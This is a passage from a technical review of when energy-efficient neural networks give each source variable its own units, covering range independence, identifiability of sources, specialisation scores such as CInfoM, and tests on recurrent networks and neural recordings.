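In one numerical test of the theorem, Dorrell and colleagues built two datasets that differed by a single data point. With the point included, the convex hull enclosed the ellipse, and every unit in the optimised network had its weights along one source axis. Without it, part of the ellipse lay outside the hull and mixed units appeared.

They also generated many datasets, found the optimal code for each and measured the largest angle between any unit's weights and the nearest source axis. An angle of zero means the code is modular. The inequality correctly identified the datasets with an angle of zero, but the multi-information of the sources did not predict the outcome.

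The small examples above show why multi-information fails. The table compares one mixed unit from each with the single-source units that would replace it.

| Data | Multi-information (bits) | Energy of the mixed unit | Energy of its replacements | Optimal code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four corners, independent | 0 | 6.00 | 4.00 | Modular |
| Three corners | 0.25 | 1.33 | 2.67 | Mixed |
| Four corners, correlation 0.96 | 0.86 | 4.08 | 4.00 | Modular |
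| Three coin-flip sources, $s_3 = s_1s_2$ | 1 | 4.00 | 6.00 | Mixed |

These experiments test the theorem in the setting for which it was proved, so they mainly confirm that the algebra is right and that numerical optimisation finds the predicted codes. The theorem gives only a yes or no answer, but in these experiments the size of the violation was also a good guide to how mixed the code became. The paper's tests of nonlinear networks, which the theorem does not cover, draw on that pattern.

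### Other activity penalties and sources with several dimensions

Squared activity is a convenient measure of energy, but it may not be the right one for neurons. With other powers above 1, the modular code's advantage also extends from independent sources to range-independent ones, because the proof relies only on the parts being nonnegative. If $a$ and $b$ are both positive, $(a+b)^p$ is larger than $a^p + b^p$ for any such power $p$.

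This extension shows that range independence is sufficient for modular codes, but for powers other than 2 there is no known counterpart of the ellipse that determines which other datasets also lead to them. The proof also replaces one mixed unit with several modular ones. With squared activity, the network can then merge all the units for one source into a single unit without raising the activity penalty. For powers above 2, merging raises the penalty, so the proof applies only if the network has spare units.

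Sources with several dimensions need separate treatment. Consider a direction on a circle, which a linear code represents through its cosine and sine. If all directions are equally common, the cosine and sine are uncorrelated, both range from −1 to 1, and the ellipse is the circle on which the data lie, so the data touch it everywhere. Under the one-dimensional theory, mixing the two variables in a unit that prefers north-east is then exactly as efficient as giving each its own unit. The sensible question is whether direction as a whole separates from other sources.

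Dorrell and colleagues prove that the best code still gives each source its own units when sources have several dimensions, provided the sources are range independent. A unit that mixes a direction with, say, a location computes one weighted sum of the direction's components and another of the location's. Those two sums are range-independent one-dimensional variables, so splitting the unit saves activity energy as before. Using separate units for the two sources also keeps the readout weights small. Range independence is again sufficient but not necessary. The exact test for one-dimensional sources compares each mixed unit with the best modular alternative, which is easy to write down. For a source with several dimensions, finding the best modular code may be as hard as solving the whole problem.

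### Rare corners and imperfect reconstruction

The theorem does not depend on how often a corner occurs. If the missing corner $(-1,-1)$ is added to the three-point dataset with a probability of one in a million, the unit $s_1 + s_2$ needs a bias of 2 to keep its activity from going negative there. That bias applies at all the other points too, so the unit's energy rises from $4/3$ to about 8. The energy of the replacement units stays at about $8/3$, so the optimal code switches from mixed to modular.

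This sensitivity comes from requiring exact reconstruction. A trained network usually minimises an average error instead, so it can get a rare point wrong. With a ReLU, the unit $s_1 + s_2$ could have zero activity at the rare corner, just as it does at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The readout would be wrong only there, and the unit would not need a bias.

In an appendix, Dorrell and colleagues demonstrate the effect with four points at the corners of a square, one with a probability of 1% and the others with 33% each. When they penalised errors heavily, the network reconstructed all four points and its code was modular. When they lowered the penalty, the network tolerated some error and mixed the sources. They give only this numerical example and leave the trade-off for future work. *Convex Efficient Coding* includes a similar identifiability result in which a mean-square error term replaces exact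 reconstruction.

A rough calculation shows what the cut-off depends on. Let $\delta$ be the probability of the rare corner, $e^2$ the squared error at that corner if the network ignores it, and $\mu$ the weight of squared error in the training objective. Ignoring the corner costs $\mu\delta e^2$ on average. It saves an amount of energy $S$ that hardly depends on $\delta$, because the saving comes from the common points. Ignoring the corner therefore pays when

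$$\delta < \frac{S}{\mu e^2} .$$

How rare a corner can be and still affect the code depends on how heavily the designer weights errors. Doubling that weight halves the minimum frequency.

Statistical dependence can therefore still matter, because a strong correlation between two sources makes some of their corners rare, and a network that tolerates errors may ignore them. With exact reconstruction, the arrangement with frequencies of 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% gives a modular code, but its margin over the most favourable mixed unit is only 2%. The corners that determine this result are as rare as the one the network ignored in the appendix experiment. For a network trained with an error term, the theorem's prediction is reliable when the corners are reasonably common, but doubtful when they are so rare that errors there hardly affect the training loss.

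## How can single variables be recovered without labels if that is impossible in general?

A network that meets the theory's conditions ends up with some units for position and others for reward, although its training data contain no labels for either. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can recover independent sources from unlabelled data in general. The two results are compatible because the impossibility theorem allows the sources to produce the data in any way, while the energy theory assumes that they do so linearly.

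### How to scramble sources without changing the data

Two or more independent sources whose values have a probability density can be mixed without changing their joint distribution. Locatello and colleagues prove that infinitely many invertible transformations do this while making each new variable depend on every source.

The proof constructs such a transformation. Suppose that position $p$ and reward $r$ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1.

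1. Replace each value with its percentile.
2. Replace each percentile with the number at that percentile of a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1).
3. Rotate the resulting pair of numbers. Independent Gaussian values form a round cloud, so the rotation does not change their distribution.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

For example, a stop with $p = 0.5$ and $r = 0$ is at the 75th and 50th percentiles, which correspond to Gaussian values of 0.67 and 0. Rotating this pair by 45° gives 0.48 and 0.48, both near the 68th percentile, so the new variables are $p' = r' = 0.37$. Over many stops, $p'$ and $r'$ are again independent and uniform between −1 and 1, but each changes whenever $p$ or $r$ does.

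Suppose that a camera turns $p$ and $r$ into images. In another world, $p'$ and $r'$ are the real sources, and the camera unscrambles them before producing the same images. The images have the same frequencies in both worlds, so a method that receives only images gives the same answer in both, which must be wrong in at least one.

Penalising statistical dependence between units does not help, because $p'$ and $r'$ are as independent as $p$ and $r$. Most methods of the time relied on a penalty of this kind. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven datasets and 50 random seeds for each setting. The random seed and the strength of the penalty seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not identify the good models without labels.

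Hyvärinen and Pajunen had published a similar result in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for the independent variables, or sources, behind a dataset. From any two measured quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$, one can construct a variable that is independent of $x_1$. One way is to rank each value of $x_2$ among the cases with the same $x_1$. The ranks are evenly spread whatever $x_1$ is, and together with $x_1$ they preserve all the information in the original pair. If independence is the only test, any measured quantity, even a single pixel, qualifies as a source.

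When the mixing is linear, a rotation of independent Gaussian sources is undetectable, but non-Gaussian sources are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to order and scale (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*). If $p$ and $r$ are independent and uniform, for instance, their sum and difference are dependent, because an extreme sum rules out a large difference.

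Extra information can also make nonlinear problems solvable. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen describes a 2017 method that achieves identifiability by using how sources change over time. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the impossibility theorem does not account for any structure that real data may have, so some models may naturally settle on the true sources. The theorem does establish that success requires assumptions about both the model and the data.

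### What linear mixing and the energy costs contribute

The scrambled code has the same activity energy as the original, even when activities must be nonnegative, so nonnegativity and activity energy don't get around the theorem by penalizing it more. Activity energy depends only on the distribution of a code's activity, and $p'$ and $r'$ have the same distribution as $p$ and $r$. Units with activities $p' + 1$ and $r' + 1$ are never negative, and their activity energy is 2.67, the same as for $A$ and $B$.

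The linear readout is what excludes them. If the observations are weighted sums of $p$ and $r$, no weighted sum of $p'$ and $r'$ can reproduce them exactly. The only remaining rivals among linear codes are linear mixtures. In matrix form the data are $X = AS$, where each row of $S$ holds the values of one source and each column of $A$ describes how one source affects the observations. (This $A$ is a matrix, not the unit $A$, and plays the role of $D$ in Theorem 2 of Whittington and colleagues.) For any invertible matrix $B$,

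$$X = AS = (AB)(B^{-1}S),$$

so the mixtures $B^{-1}S$ fit the data as well as the sources do. The energy costs rank these equally good fits, with nonnegativity breaking the tie between rotations.

The ranking finds the true sources only if they are the variables whose extreme values combine freely enough. Locatello and colleagues say any method needs an assumption about the data, and this is the one needed here. Suppose that the true $p$ and $r$ fill a diamond, so that rewards are extreme only near the middle of the track. The sum and the difference of $p$ and $r$ then fill a square. If the columns of $A$ are perpendicular and equally long, the code ranked best has one unit for the sum and another for the difference. The code looks modular, but neither unit corresponds to a true source, and the mistake cannot be detected from the unlabelled data.

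### When the sources overlap in the data

*Convex Efficient Coding* extends the ellipse test to any $A$ with linearly independent columns. The limit on overlap given earlier for two independent, uniform sources is a special case of this result.

The proof starts from the difficulty that, when codes are optimised directly, a code better than all its neighbours might still not be the best. A code whose first unit carries position and second carries reward is as good as the same code with the units swapped. But averaging the two codes gives both units the same activity, from which neither source can be recovered, so the good codes are separated by bad ones.

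The solution is to optimise the similarity matrix instead. Each entry in this matrix is the product of a unit's activities at two data points, summed over all units, so swapping units leaves it unchanged. The total loss is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of this matrix, so a local minimum is also the global one. A modular code is therefore optimal if no small change improves it. The argument first assumes more units than data points, but one more unit than there are sources is enough.

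The resulting condition is called tight scattering. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the sources, $v_j$ the variance of source $j$, and $m_j$ the distance from its mean to its nearer extreme. The ellipse is again $x^{\mathsf T}F^{-1}x = 1$, but now

$$F = \lambda D(A^{\mathsf T}A)D - \lambda (A^{\mathsf T}A)^{-1} - \Sigma, \qquad D_{jj}^2 = \frac{v_j + m_j^2 + \lambda\big[(A^{\mathsf T}A)^{-1}\big]_{jj}}{\lambda\,(A^{\mathsf T}A)_{jj}},$$

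where $D$ is diagonal. (The definition in the paper's appendix inverts the fraction by mistake.) The sources are tightly scattered if the convex hull of the data encloses the ellipse and the two touch only in the directions of the source axes. The optimal code recovers the sources if and only if this holds. The second requirement excludes ties, such as the one between all rotations of the code for a direction on a circle.

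The effect of overlap is easiest to see with two sources that have the same variance $v$ and the same distance $m$. Let $\kappa$ be their covariance, and let the columns of $A$ have length 1 and an angle with cosine $c$. The diagonal entries of $F$ are then $m^2$, as they are without overlap, and the other entries are

$$f = c\,(v + m^2) + \frac{2\lambda c}{1-c^2} - \kappa .$$

The weight penalty favours units that respond to both sources with the same sign when $c$ is positive and with opposite signs when $c$ is negative. Positive correlation favours a unit that computes the difference between the sources, so when overlap and correlation have the same sign, their effects partly cancel.

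The table gives the limits for $\lambda = 1$, using the four-corner and three-point datasets of the previous section.

| Data | Optimal code without overlap | Cosines for which the optimal code is modular |
|---|---|---|
| Four corners, uncorrelated | Modular | −0.24 to 0.24 |
| Four corners, correlation 0.5 | Modular | −0.12 to 0.35 |
| Four corners, correlation 0.96 | Modular | −0.01 to 0.44 |
| Three points, one corner missing | Mixed | −0.37 to −0.20 |

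In the third row, a slight negative overlap makes the optimal code mix the sources, but a substantial positive overlap does not. In the last row, overlap makes the code modular, because the missing corner favours the unit $s_1 + s_2$ and a negative cosine makes this unit inefficient. If the cosine is too far below zero, a unit that computes the difference becomes efficient and the code mixes again.

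*Convex Efficient Coding* confirms both effects numerically. On one dataset, the network was modular when the columns were perpendicular and mixed when the cosine between them was negative. On another, perpendicular columns gave a mixed network, and the network was modular when the columns were suitably aligned.

Tight scattering is a condition on $S$ and $A$, which are unknown without labels. So the theorem can explain why a network recovered known sources, but it can't show that the variables in an unlabelled network are the true ones.

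### When is the tuning of each unit unique?

If a network's best code could be rotated freely, the individual units of an equally good network could respond quite differently. *Convex Efficient Coding* addresses this problem too. When only one similarity matrix minimizes the total loss, all optimal codes are rotations or reflections of one another, and only those that keep activity nonnegative are allowed.

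With two units, each data point can be plotted in a plane, with the units' activities as its coordinates. If each unit is silent at some point where the other is active, the data reach both axes. Any rotation then makes some activity negative, and the only other permitted code swaps the units. If the data lie in a wedge narrower than 90°, they can be rotated without making any activity negative.

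The paper illustrates this with two units that each fire around one place on a line, as the brain's place cells do. The tuning is unique when the places are far enough apart, but if the responses overlap too much, a rotation produces units with differently shaped responses and the same similarity matrix.

Theorem 2 of the paper gives a sufficient condition, for any number of units, for every optimal code to contain the same units in some order. It involves the ellipsoids that are centred on the average activity and just reach zero activity for every unit. The condition holds if the convex hull of the activity patterns encloses at least one of these ellipsoids and touches it only in the directions of the unit axes.

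The paper conjectures that the condition is also necessary, but a small example contradicts this. Two units with the activity patterns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ have unique tuning because the data reach both axes. The first unit is silent only in the pattern $(0,1)$, so to meet the condition, an enclosed ellipse would have to touch the axis there. It would then bulge above 1, outside the data, so the condition fails.

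Some populations have only partly unique tuning. For example, the units that encode a direction on a circle can be rotated among themselves without making the code any worse. Even so, Dorrell and colleagues found that, in the problem they studied, no optimal code mixes such a group with variables that are range independent of it.

These results depend on penalties. The paper cites Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), who found that linear networks with the same function can have completely unrelated similarity matrices if nothing else constrains the networks. A neuroscientist who infers a brain area's function from single-neuron tuning is therefore assuming that the area is close to an energy-efficient optimum.

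### Earlier methods that use nonnegativity

Nonnegativity was used in source recovery long before this theory. Plumbley's nonnegative ICA (2002, 2003) assumes that the sources themselves are nonnegative and independent. In the energy theory, the sources can be correlated, and they can have either sign because each unit adds a bias.

Matrix factorisation is closer in form. It splits a table of data $X$ into a product $AS$, and in the nonnegative version neither factor has negative entries. Donoho and Stodden showed in 2003 that the factors are identifiable if the data are spread widely enough. *Convex Efficient Coding* describes their condition as requiring the cone formed by the data to contain a circular "ice-cream cone" that lies inside the region of nonnegative values. Tatli and Erdogan proved related results in 2021 for sources confined to a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a cube.

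All of these factorisation results fix in advance the shape that the data must surround. In tight scattering, that shape is an ellipse that changes with $A$, because the network's weights are penalised and the size of the penalty depends on how the sources overlap. The earlier conditions are also only sufficient, so a dataset that fails them may still have identifiable factors. *Convex Efficient Coding* claims, to its authors' knowledge, the first necessary and sufficient condition for semi-nonnegative factorisation, where only one factor must be nonnegative. This condition is necessary and sufficient for one particular algorithm, the linear network with both energy penalties, so a different method could still recover the sources from data that fail tight scattering.

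### Nonlinear mixing and the Shapes3D experiments

The linear theorems are only a guide for most realistic data, because photographs, for example, are not weighted sums of position, colour and shape. Whittington and colleagues therefore tested their constraints on nonlinear data, including Shapes3D, a standard set of synthetic images of simple objects that vary in six factors, such as the object's shape and colour.

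The researchers used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number, and training penalises departures from a standard Gaussian. Part of this penalty is proportional to the squared mean, so it already acts as an activity penalty. They added a ReLU, which keeps the means nonnegative, and a penalty on the weights.

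They scored the networks with the mutual information gap. For each factor, this is the difference between how much information the most informative unit and the second most informative unit carry about the factor, divided by the factor's total information (its entropy). A high average means that each factor has one dominant unit, which is stricter than modularity.

Scores rose with the strength of the weight penalty. They were generally higher than those of any β-VAE, a standard method that multiplies the Gaussian penalty by a factor β. Adding a ReLU to the β-VAE also improved its scores, which is the most direct evidence that nonnegativity matters for images. The networks with the new constraints scored high and also reconstructed their inputs accurately. Whittington and colleagues describe the results as competitive with, and often better than, those of the many models in Locatello and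 colleagues' study.

The experiment used only five random seeds, and in this field the seed can matter more than the method. Computing the score requires the true factors, so using it to choose the weight penalty would require labels. Shapes3D also contains every combination of its six factors, which makes them independent by design, so the experiment did not test correlated factors or missing combinations of extreme values.

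They also don't show why the network recovers the true factors rather than a scrambled set. A scrambled set would have the same activity energy and could be just as nonnegative, so some other property of the network must favor the true factors. A likely candidate is the decoder, the part that reconstructs the image. It would have to unscramble the factors first, which probably takes larger weights. Scores rise with the weight penalty, which fits this explanation but does not establish it.

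Whittington and colleagues also trained deep autoencoders on artificial nonlinear mixtures of independent sources, and only the networks with all the constraints separated the sources. Their theorems cover only linear codes, so this evidence is empirical. The proofs of nonlinear recovery that they cite make different assumptions, for example that an observed extra variable influences the sources, or that the sources are non-Gaussian and the mixing function preserves small distances.

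## How can a unit's specialisation be measured when the variables are correlated?

The scores that Whittington and colleagues gave their networks suit independent sources, which those experiments used. When sources are correlated, the same scores fall even if every unit depends on exactly one source. The range theory predicts that networks stay modular under many kinds of correlation, so an experimenter testing it with these scores would see them fall and wrongly reject the theory.

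### Scores built for independent sources

Both scores start from the mutual information $I(z_j; s_i)$, the number of bits that the activity of unit $j$ gives about source $i$. The simplest way to estimate it is to sort the activities into bins and count how often each bin occurs with each value of the source.

The mutual information gap, the score for the Shapes3D networks, goes source by source. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and with $k$ sources it is

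$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac1k\sum_{i}\frac{I_{(1)i}-I_{(2)i}}{H(s_i)},$$

where $I_{(1)i}$ and $I_{(2)i}$ are the two highest values of the units' information about source $i$, and $H(s_i)$ is the source's entropy. A code with one unit per source scores 1. If each of those units has an identical twin, the score drops to 0, although the code is still modular.

The score that Whittington and colleagues used for their six-source networks, the mutual information ratio, goes unit by unit instead:

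$$r_j = \frac{\max_i I(z_j;s_i)}{\sum_i I(z_j;s_i)}, \qquad \mathrm{MIR} = \frac{\bar r - 1/k}{1-1/k}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average of $r_j$ over the active units. Whittington and colleagues do not offer the ratio as a gold standard, and they point out that it looks low even for nearly perfect codes. For example, a unit with 1 bit about its own source and 0.05 bits about each of five others has a share of 0.8 and a score of 0.76. If all the units carry information about other sources to the same degree, the gap is 0.95.

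InfoM, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the same form as the ratio. Neither measure checks whether the code represents every source. A network whose only active unit encodes one source and ignores the rest gets a perfect score, so the score means little unless the network's error on its task is also known.

### A pure unit with a poor score

Suppose that position is either the start or the far end, and reward is either small or large, with both values of each variable equally common. On 90% of stops, the small reward comes at the start or the large reward comes at the far end. Unit $A$ copies position exactly and does not respond to reward.

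$A$ carries 1 bit about position. Because position predicts reward, $A$ also carries $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits about reward, where 0.47 is the entropy of an event with a probability of 10%. Position's share of the total is $1/1.53 = 0.65$, which gives a rescaled score of about 0.31. A unit that responds to two independent sources, with 65% of its information about one of them, also scores 0.31, so the score does not distinguish the two cases.

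The table repeats the calculation for a network with two units, one copying position and the other copying reward. The code is perfectly modular in every row.

| How often the sources agree | Multi-information (bits) | Mutual information gap | Mutual information ratio | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 1 |
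| 98% | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 1 |

The last row shows the arrangement with frequencies of 49%, 1%, 1% and 49%. The theory predicts a modular code for this arrangement, and a network that matched the prediction exactly would have a ratio of 0.08.

### Conditioning on the other sources

The last column shows the remedy that Dorrell and colleagues adopted, conditional InfoM or CInfoM. It replaces each entry by the information that a unit gives about a source when the values of all the other sources are already known:

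$$C_{ij} = \frac{I(z_j; s_i \mid s_{-i})}{H(s_i \mid s_{-i})},$$

where $s_{-i}$ stands for every source except $i$. The denominator is the uncertainty about source $i$ that remains once the others are known, so each entry lies between 0 and 1. The rest of the calculation is the same as for InfoM.

In the example, $A$ gives no further information about the reward once the position is known, so the reward entry is 0. Once the reward is known, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the position remain, and $A$ removes all of it, so the position entry is 1 and the score is perfect. A unit that sums position and reward has two entries of 1 and a score of 0.

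Conditioning also detects a kind of mixing that the unconditional scores miss. For example, if position and reward are independent and a unit is active only when they disagree, its activity alone gives no information about either source, and the unconditional share is zero divided by zero. Once one source is known, the activity determines the other, so both conditional entries are 1 and the score is 0, as it should be for a unit that depends on both.

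To estimate the conditional information, Dorrell and colleagues subtract one ordinary mutual information from another:

$$I(z_j; s_i \mid s_{-i}) = I(z_j; s) - I(z_j; s_{-i}).$$

One method treats every combination of source values as one label and uses a nearest-neighbour estimator. For each data point, the estimator finds the distance in activity to nearby points with the same label, then counts how many points of any label lie within that distance. If few of those points have other labels, the unit separates the labels well. The method needs sources with discrete values and several data points per label, and the number of labels multiplies with each added source, so three sources with 21 values each give 9,261 labels.

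In some experiments the sources are the targets of a linear readout, so the network can use only what a weighted sum of activities can extract. For these, Dorrell and colleagues measure how much a unit's activity improves a linear or logistic regression's predictions of the sources, instead of measuring information. The two measures can disagree. For example, if position is spread evenly around zero, a unit whose activity is the square of position carries a lot of information about position but does not improve a linear regression's predictions of it. For recurrent networks that generate two oscillations, they use a simpler proxy for information, the share of each unit's frequency spectrum that lies at each of the two task frequencies.

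CInfoM, like the theory, is weak when the other sources determine source $i$ completely or almost completely. If they determine it completely, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. This happens with the three coin flips with $s_3 = s_1s_2$, since any two of them fix the third. If they almost determine it, the score depends on very few data points. When position and reward agree on 98% of stops, a sample of 1,000 stops contains about 20 disagreements, and only those 20 can distinguish a position unit from a reward unit. An estimation error of 0.01 bits is negligible for a one-bit source, but dividing by the remaining 0.14 bits turns it into an error of 7%. The disagreements are also the rare corners that a network trained with an error term may ignore, so the score is least reliable where the theory's prediction is most in doubt.

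### Measuring the dependence between the sources

A test of the theory also needs a measure of how far the sources are from independent, and one that is comparable across datasets. Multi-information alone does not serve, because its maximum depends on how many sources there are and how many values they take. Dorrell and colleagues divide it by that maximum:

$$\mathrm{NSI} = \frac{\sum_i H(s_i) - H(s)}{\sum_i H(s_i) - \max_i H(s_i)}.$$

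The numerator is the multi-information. The denominator is its largest possible value, because the joint entropy $H(s)$ is at least the entropy of the most uncertain source. The normalised source multi-information is therefore 0 for independent sources and 1 when one source determines all the others. It is 0.27 for the arrangement with one corner missing and 0.86 for the arrangement with all corners and 98% agreement.

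By design, NSI ignores where in the range the dependence arises, so an experimenter can build datasets with equal NSI, some with missing corners and some without, and compare the CInfoM of networks trained on each. If statistical dependence drove mixing, the two groups would have similar CInfoM. Dorrell and colleagues use this comparison in their simulations of nonlinear networks.

### When the experimenter has not recorded every variable

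Conditioning only works for variables that are in the analysis. Dorrell and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a linear recurrent network, which updates its activity step by step, trained with the usual nonnegativity and energy penalties. An agent moves north, south, east or west in a room laid out as a three-by-three grid that wraps around at the edges. The network receives the locations of three objects relative to the agent at the start, then only the agent's moves. At each step it must report the displacement of all three objects.

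According to the paper's appendix, the objects were placed independently at random in 80% of the rooms, although the illustration in the main text labels the split as half and half. In the other rooms they formed a diagonal line, with the first object one step north-east of the second and the second one step north-east of the third. The locations were therefore correlated, but every combination could occur. As the theory predicts, each unit of the trained network carried information about the location of only one object, given the locations of the other two.

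The researchers then repeated the analysis as if they did not know that the third object existed. The units for the first two objects still looked pure, but the units for the third now carried information about both of the others and looked mixed.

With nine possible positions and the 80% figure, a unit that encoded the third object's displacement exactly would carry 3.17 bits about it and only about 0.17 bits about each of the other two. If the analysis leaves out the third object, only those two equal amounts remain, so a score based on shares of the information is 0, the value for a perfectly mixed unit. The only sign of the error is that the unit's total measured information is low, which is also often true of real neurons because they are noisy.

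The same artefact could occur in recordings. Hardcastle and colleagues counted mixed entorhinal neurons with a test that keeps only variables that improve prediction. The test protects against correlations among position, direction and speed, but not against a fourth, unmeasured variable. Dorrell and colleagues accept that many of those neurons probably are mixed. Their simulation shows that the artefact is possible, but not how common it is.

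### How much apparent mixing comes from correlated behaviour?

One recent estimate for real neurons covers only the variables that the experimenters recorded. In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in CA1, a region of the hippocampus, from 16 mice exploring freely over 64 sessions. They used calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein brightens when a neuron is active, and tested every neuron against 17 behavioural variables, including position, speed, head direction, rearing and contact with objects.

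Calcium signals and behaviour both change slowly, so unrelated traces can drift together and appear related. To correct for this, the researchers shifted each neuron's trace in time relative to the behaviour, wrapping the end round to the beginning, and recomputed the mutual information for many shifts. They counted a neuron as selective only if its real value was unusually high compared with the shifted ones. In synthetic recordings where 5% of the pairs were truly related, only 6–13% of the relations reported by tests without this control were real.

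By this criterion, 25.8% of the CA1 neurons were selective for at least one variable, and 19.0% of those (1,480 neurons) were selective for two or more. After the researchers allowed for correlations between the variables, 868 of the 1,480 remained, a drop of 41.4% that they attribute to correlated behaviour.

Most of that drop came from two criteria applied before the statistical test of each neuron. The first is a set of priority rules that the researchers had fixed in advance, based on earlier analyses of their behavioural data. Freezing is a part of resting, for instance, and locomotor states such as walking are defined by speed, so a neuron that seems selective for both variables in such a pair is counted as selective for only one. The second criterion merges position with zones of the arena, such as corners, when the neuron's preferred place lies in that zone. If two variables are not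 significantly related, the neuron keeps both. The remaining pairs go to a test of conditional information, the same quantity that underlies CInfoM. Both selectivities survived in 92.7% of the 260 pairs tested, so the test removed a selectivity in only about 19 pairs.

The 41% therefore mainly measures double counting among overlapping descriptions of the same behaviour. Any study that tests neurons against a long list of behaviours will have this source of spurious mixing, but the percentage would change with the list and doesn't carry over to a study with three well-separated variables.

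Some of the neurons that remained mixed may also respond to only one variable. Pospelov and colleagues generated synthetic neurons that were each selective for one variable in the recorded behaviour, and 4.5% of them were still classed as selective for two or more. The share among the selective CA1 neurons was 11.2%. If the error rate is the same in the real data, more than a third of the neurons still classed as mixed could be errors of this kind. When objects never move, the method also cannot separate selectivity for an object from selectivity for its place, because the two never differ in the recordings.

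### Information that a network carries but does not use

All of these scores measure what can be read from a unit's activity, which can differ from what the network relies on. For example, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained ten recurrent networks of 256 units to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a context signal. In each network they found the single direction in activity space (a weighted sum of all the units) that best predicted the strength of the motion. It accounted for about 77% of the variance, but deleting it at every time step changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

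They therefore prefer an ablation test, in which they disable part of the network and see which task's performance drops. First they train a transformation $Q$ that divides the 256 activities into three blocks, so that a linear readout from the first block can perform task 1 and a linear readout from the second can perform task 2. The third block, the residual, holds everything else. Then they run the network on new trials, and at every time step they apply $Q$, set one block to zero, transform back and let the network continue.

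The result is a double dissociation index. Let $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ be the loss of accuracy on the task that a block is supposed to serve, and $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ the collateral loss on the other task. With two blocks there are two of each, and

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\Big(\min(\Delta^{\text{sel}}_1, \Delta^{\text{sel}}_2) - \max(\Delta^{\text{col}}_1,\Delta^{\text{col}}_2),\; 0\Big).$$

In the motion and colour networks, for example, intact accuracy was 87% on both tasks. Zeroing the motion block cut motion accuracy to 51% and colour accuracy to 84%. Zeroing the colour block cut colour accuracy to 56% and motion accuracy to 85%. The smaller intended loss is 31 points and the larger collateral loss is 4 points, so the index is about 0.28.

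### Are units the right level?

The restrictions on $Q$ determine what kind of modularity the test can find. If $Q$ can only sort the units into groups, the index measures specialisation of units. If $Q$ can rotate the activity, the index measures whether perpendicular directions serve different tasks. The loosest version lets $Q$ be any invertible linear map, with a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others.

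Saha and colleagues applied all three to networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks that Yang and colleagues designed in 2019. They compared a task that requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with one that requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli. These two tasks have no computation in common. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU whose output is always positive, and others used tanh, whose output runs from −1 to 1.

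| Activation | Groups of units | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The researchers formed the groups in the first column by ranking units by fractional task variance, which is the difference between a unit's variances in the two tasks divided by their sum. It is 1 or −1 for a unit that varies in only one task. Its absolute value was above 0.5 for 74% of units in the softplus networks and 30% in the tanh networks. In the tanh networks, a learned grouping had an index of 0.08, little better than the ranking.

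The contrast between the two activation functions fits the energy theory, in which a preference for single-source units requires nonnegative activity. It doesn't test the theory, because the training that Saha and colleagues describe includes no penalty on activity or weights.

In the theory's own setting, separation along directions does not distinguish one code from another. Whenever a linear readout can recover every source exactly, some invertible linear map puts each source in its own coordinate, whether or not the sources are correlated. In the running example, rotating the mixed units $C$ and $D$ gives back $A$ and $B$. The codes that the theory compares therefore differ only in whether the units line up with the sources, so units are the right level for asking how efficient a code is. Directions matter for asking whether someone can disrupt one computation and spare another, and the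 tanh networks show that a search among units alone can miss a separation that exists.

Such a separation is not guaranteed in a nonlinear recurrent network, so finding one is informative. The controls support the result. In the motion and colour networks, the real maps had an index of 0.26, compared with 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled targets and about 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of stretching.

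Still, the test shows less than the paper's title suggests. The 0.47 is the best result across all the block sizes and stretching limits that the researchers tried. The index cannot go below zero, so 0.00 means only that collateral damage at least matched the intended damage, and the tanh networks do contain some specialised units. For pairs of tasks that share part of their computation, even the linear map gave values near zero in tanh networks (0.000 and 0.002). Zeroing the residual block in the motion and colour networks lowered performance on both tasks by about 15 points. Nobody retrained the networks after the ablation, so the test cannot show whether a disabled ability would come back, which matters if the goal is to delete it.

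The evidence for the claims about image and language models is weaker, because Saha and colleagues did no ablations on those models. They trained $Q$ to separate an image's content from its style and checked which images lay closest together in each block. In one image model, Swin-Base, an image's neighbours in the style block were 16 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content block. When they only regrouped the units, the factor was 1.1. The training images combined each of 800 photographs with each of 800 painting styles, so content and style were independent and no combination was missing. The method failed when they tried to separate an image's exact content from the category of the digit it showed, which the content determines.

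## Do nonlinear and recurrent networks behave as the theory predicts?

The theorems cover only linear codes, but units in most trained networks are nonlinear because they switch off over part of their range. The correction by Whittington and colleagues gives a mixed nonlinear code that uses half the activity energy of the best linear code, so experiments are needed to show whether nonlinear networks become modular under the same conditions.

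So far, nonlinear and recurrent networks have behaved broadly as the theory predicts. Small networks trained with energy penalties usually give each source its own units, and units mix sources more when extreme combinations are removed from the data than when the sources are made dependent in other ways. But the shift from separate to mixed units is gradual, and it does not always begin where the linear theory predicts.

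### Deep networks with distorted inputs

Whittington and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers of 180 to 188 units on the same rotated mixtures of six independent sources that they used for their networks with one hidden layer. With penalties on activity and weights in every layer, all five layers developed separate units for each source.

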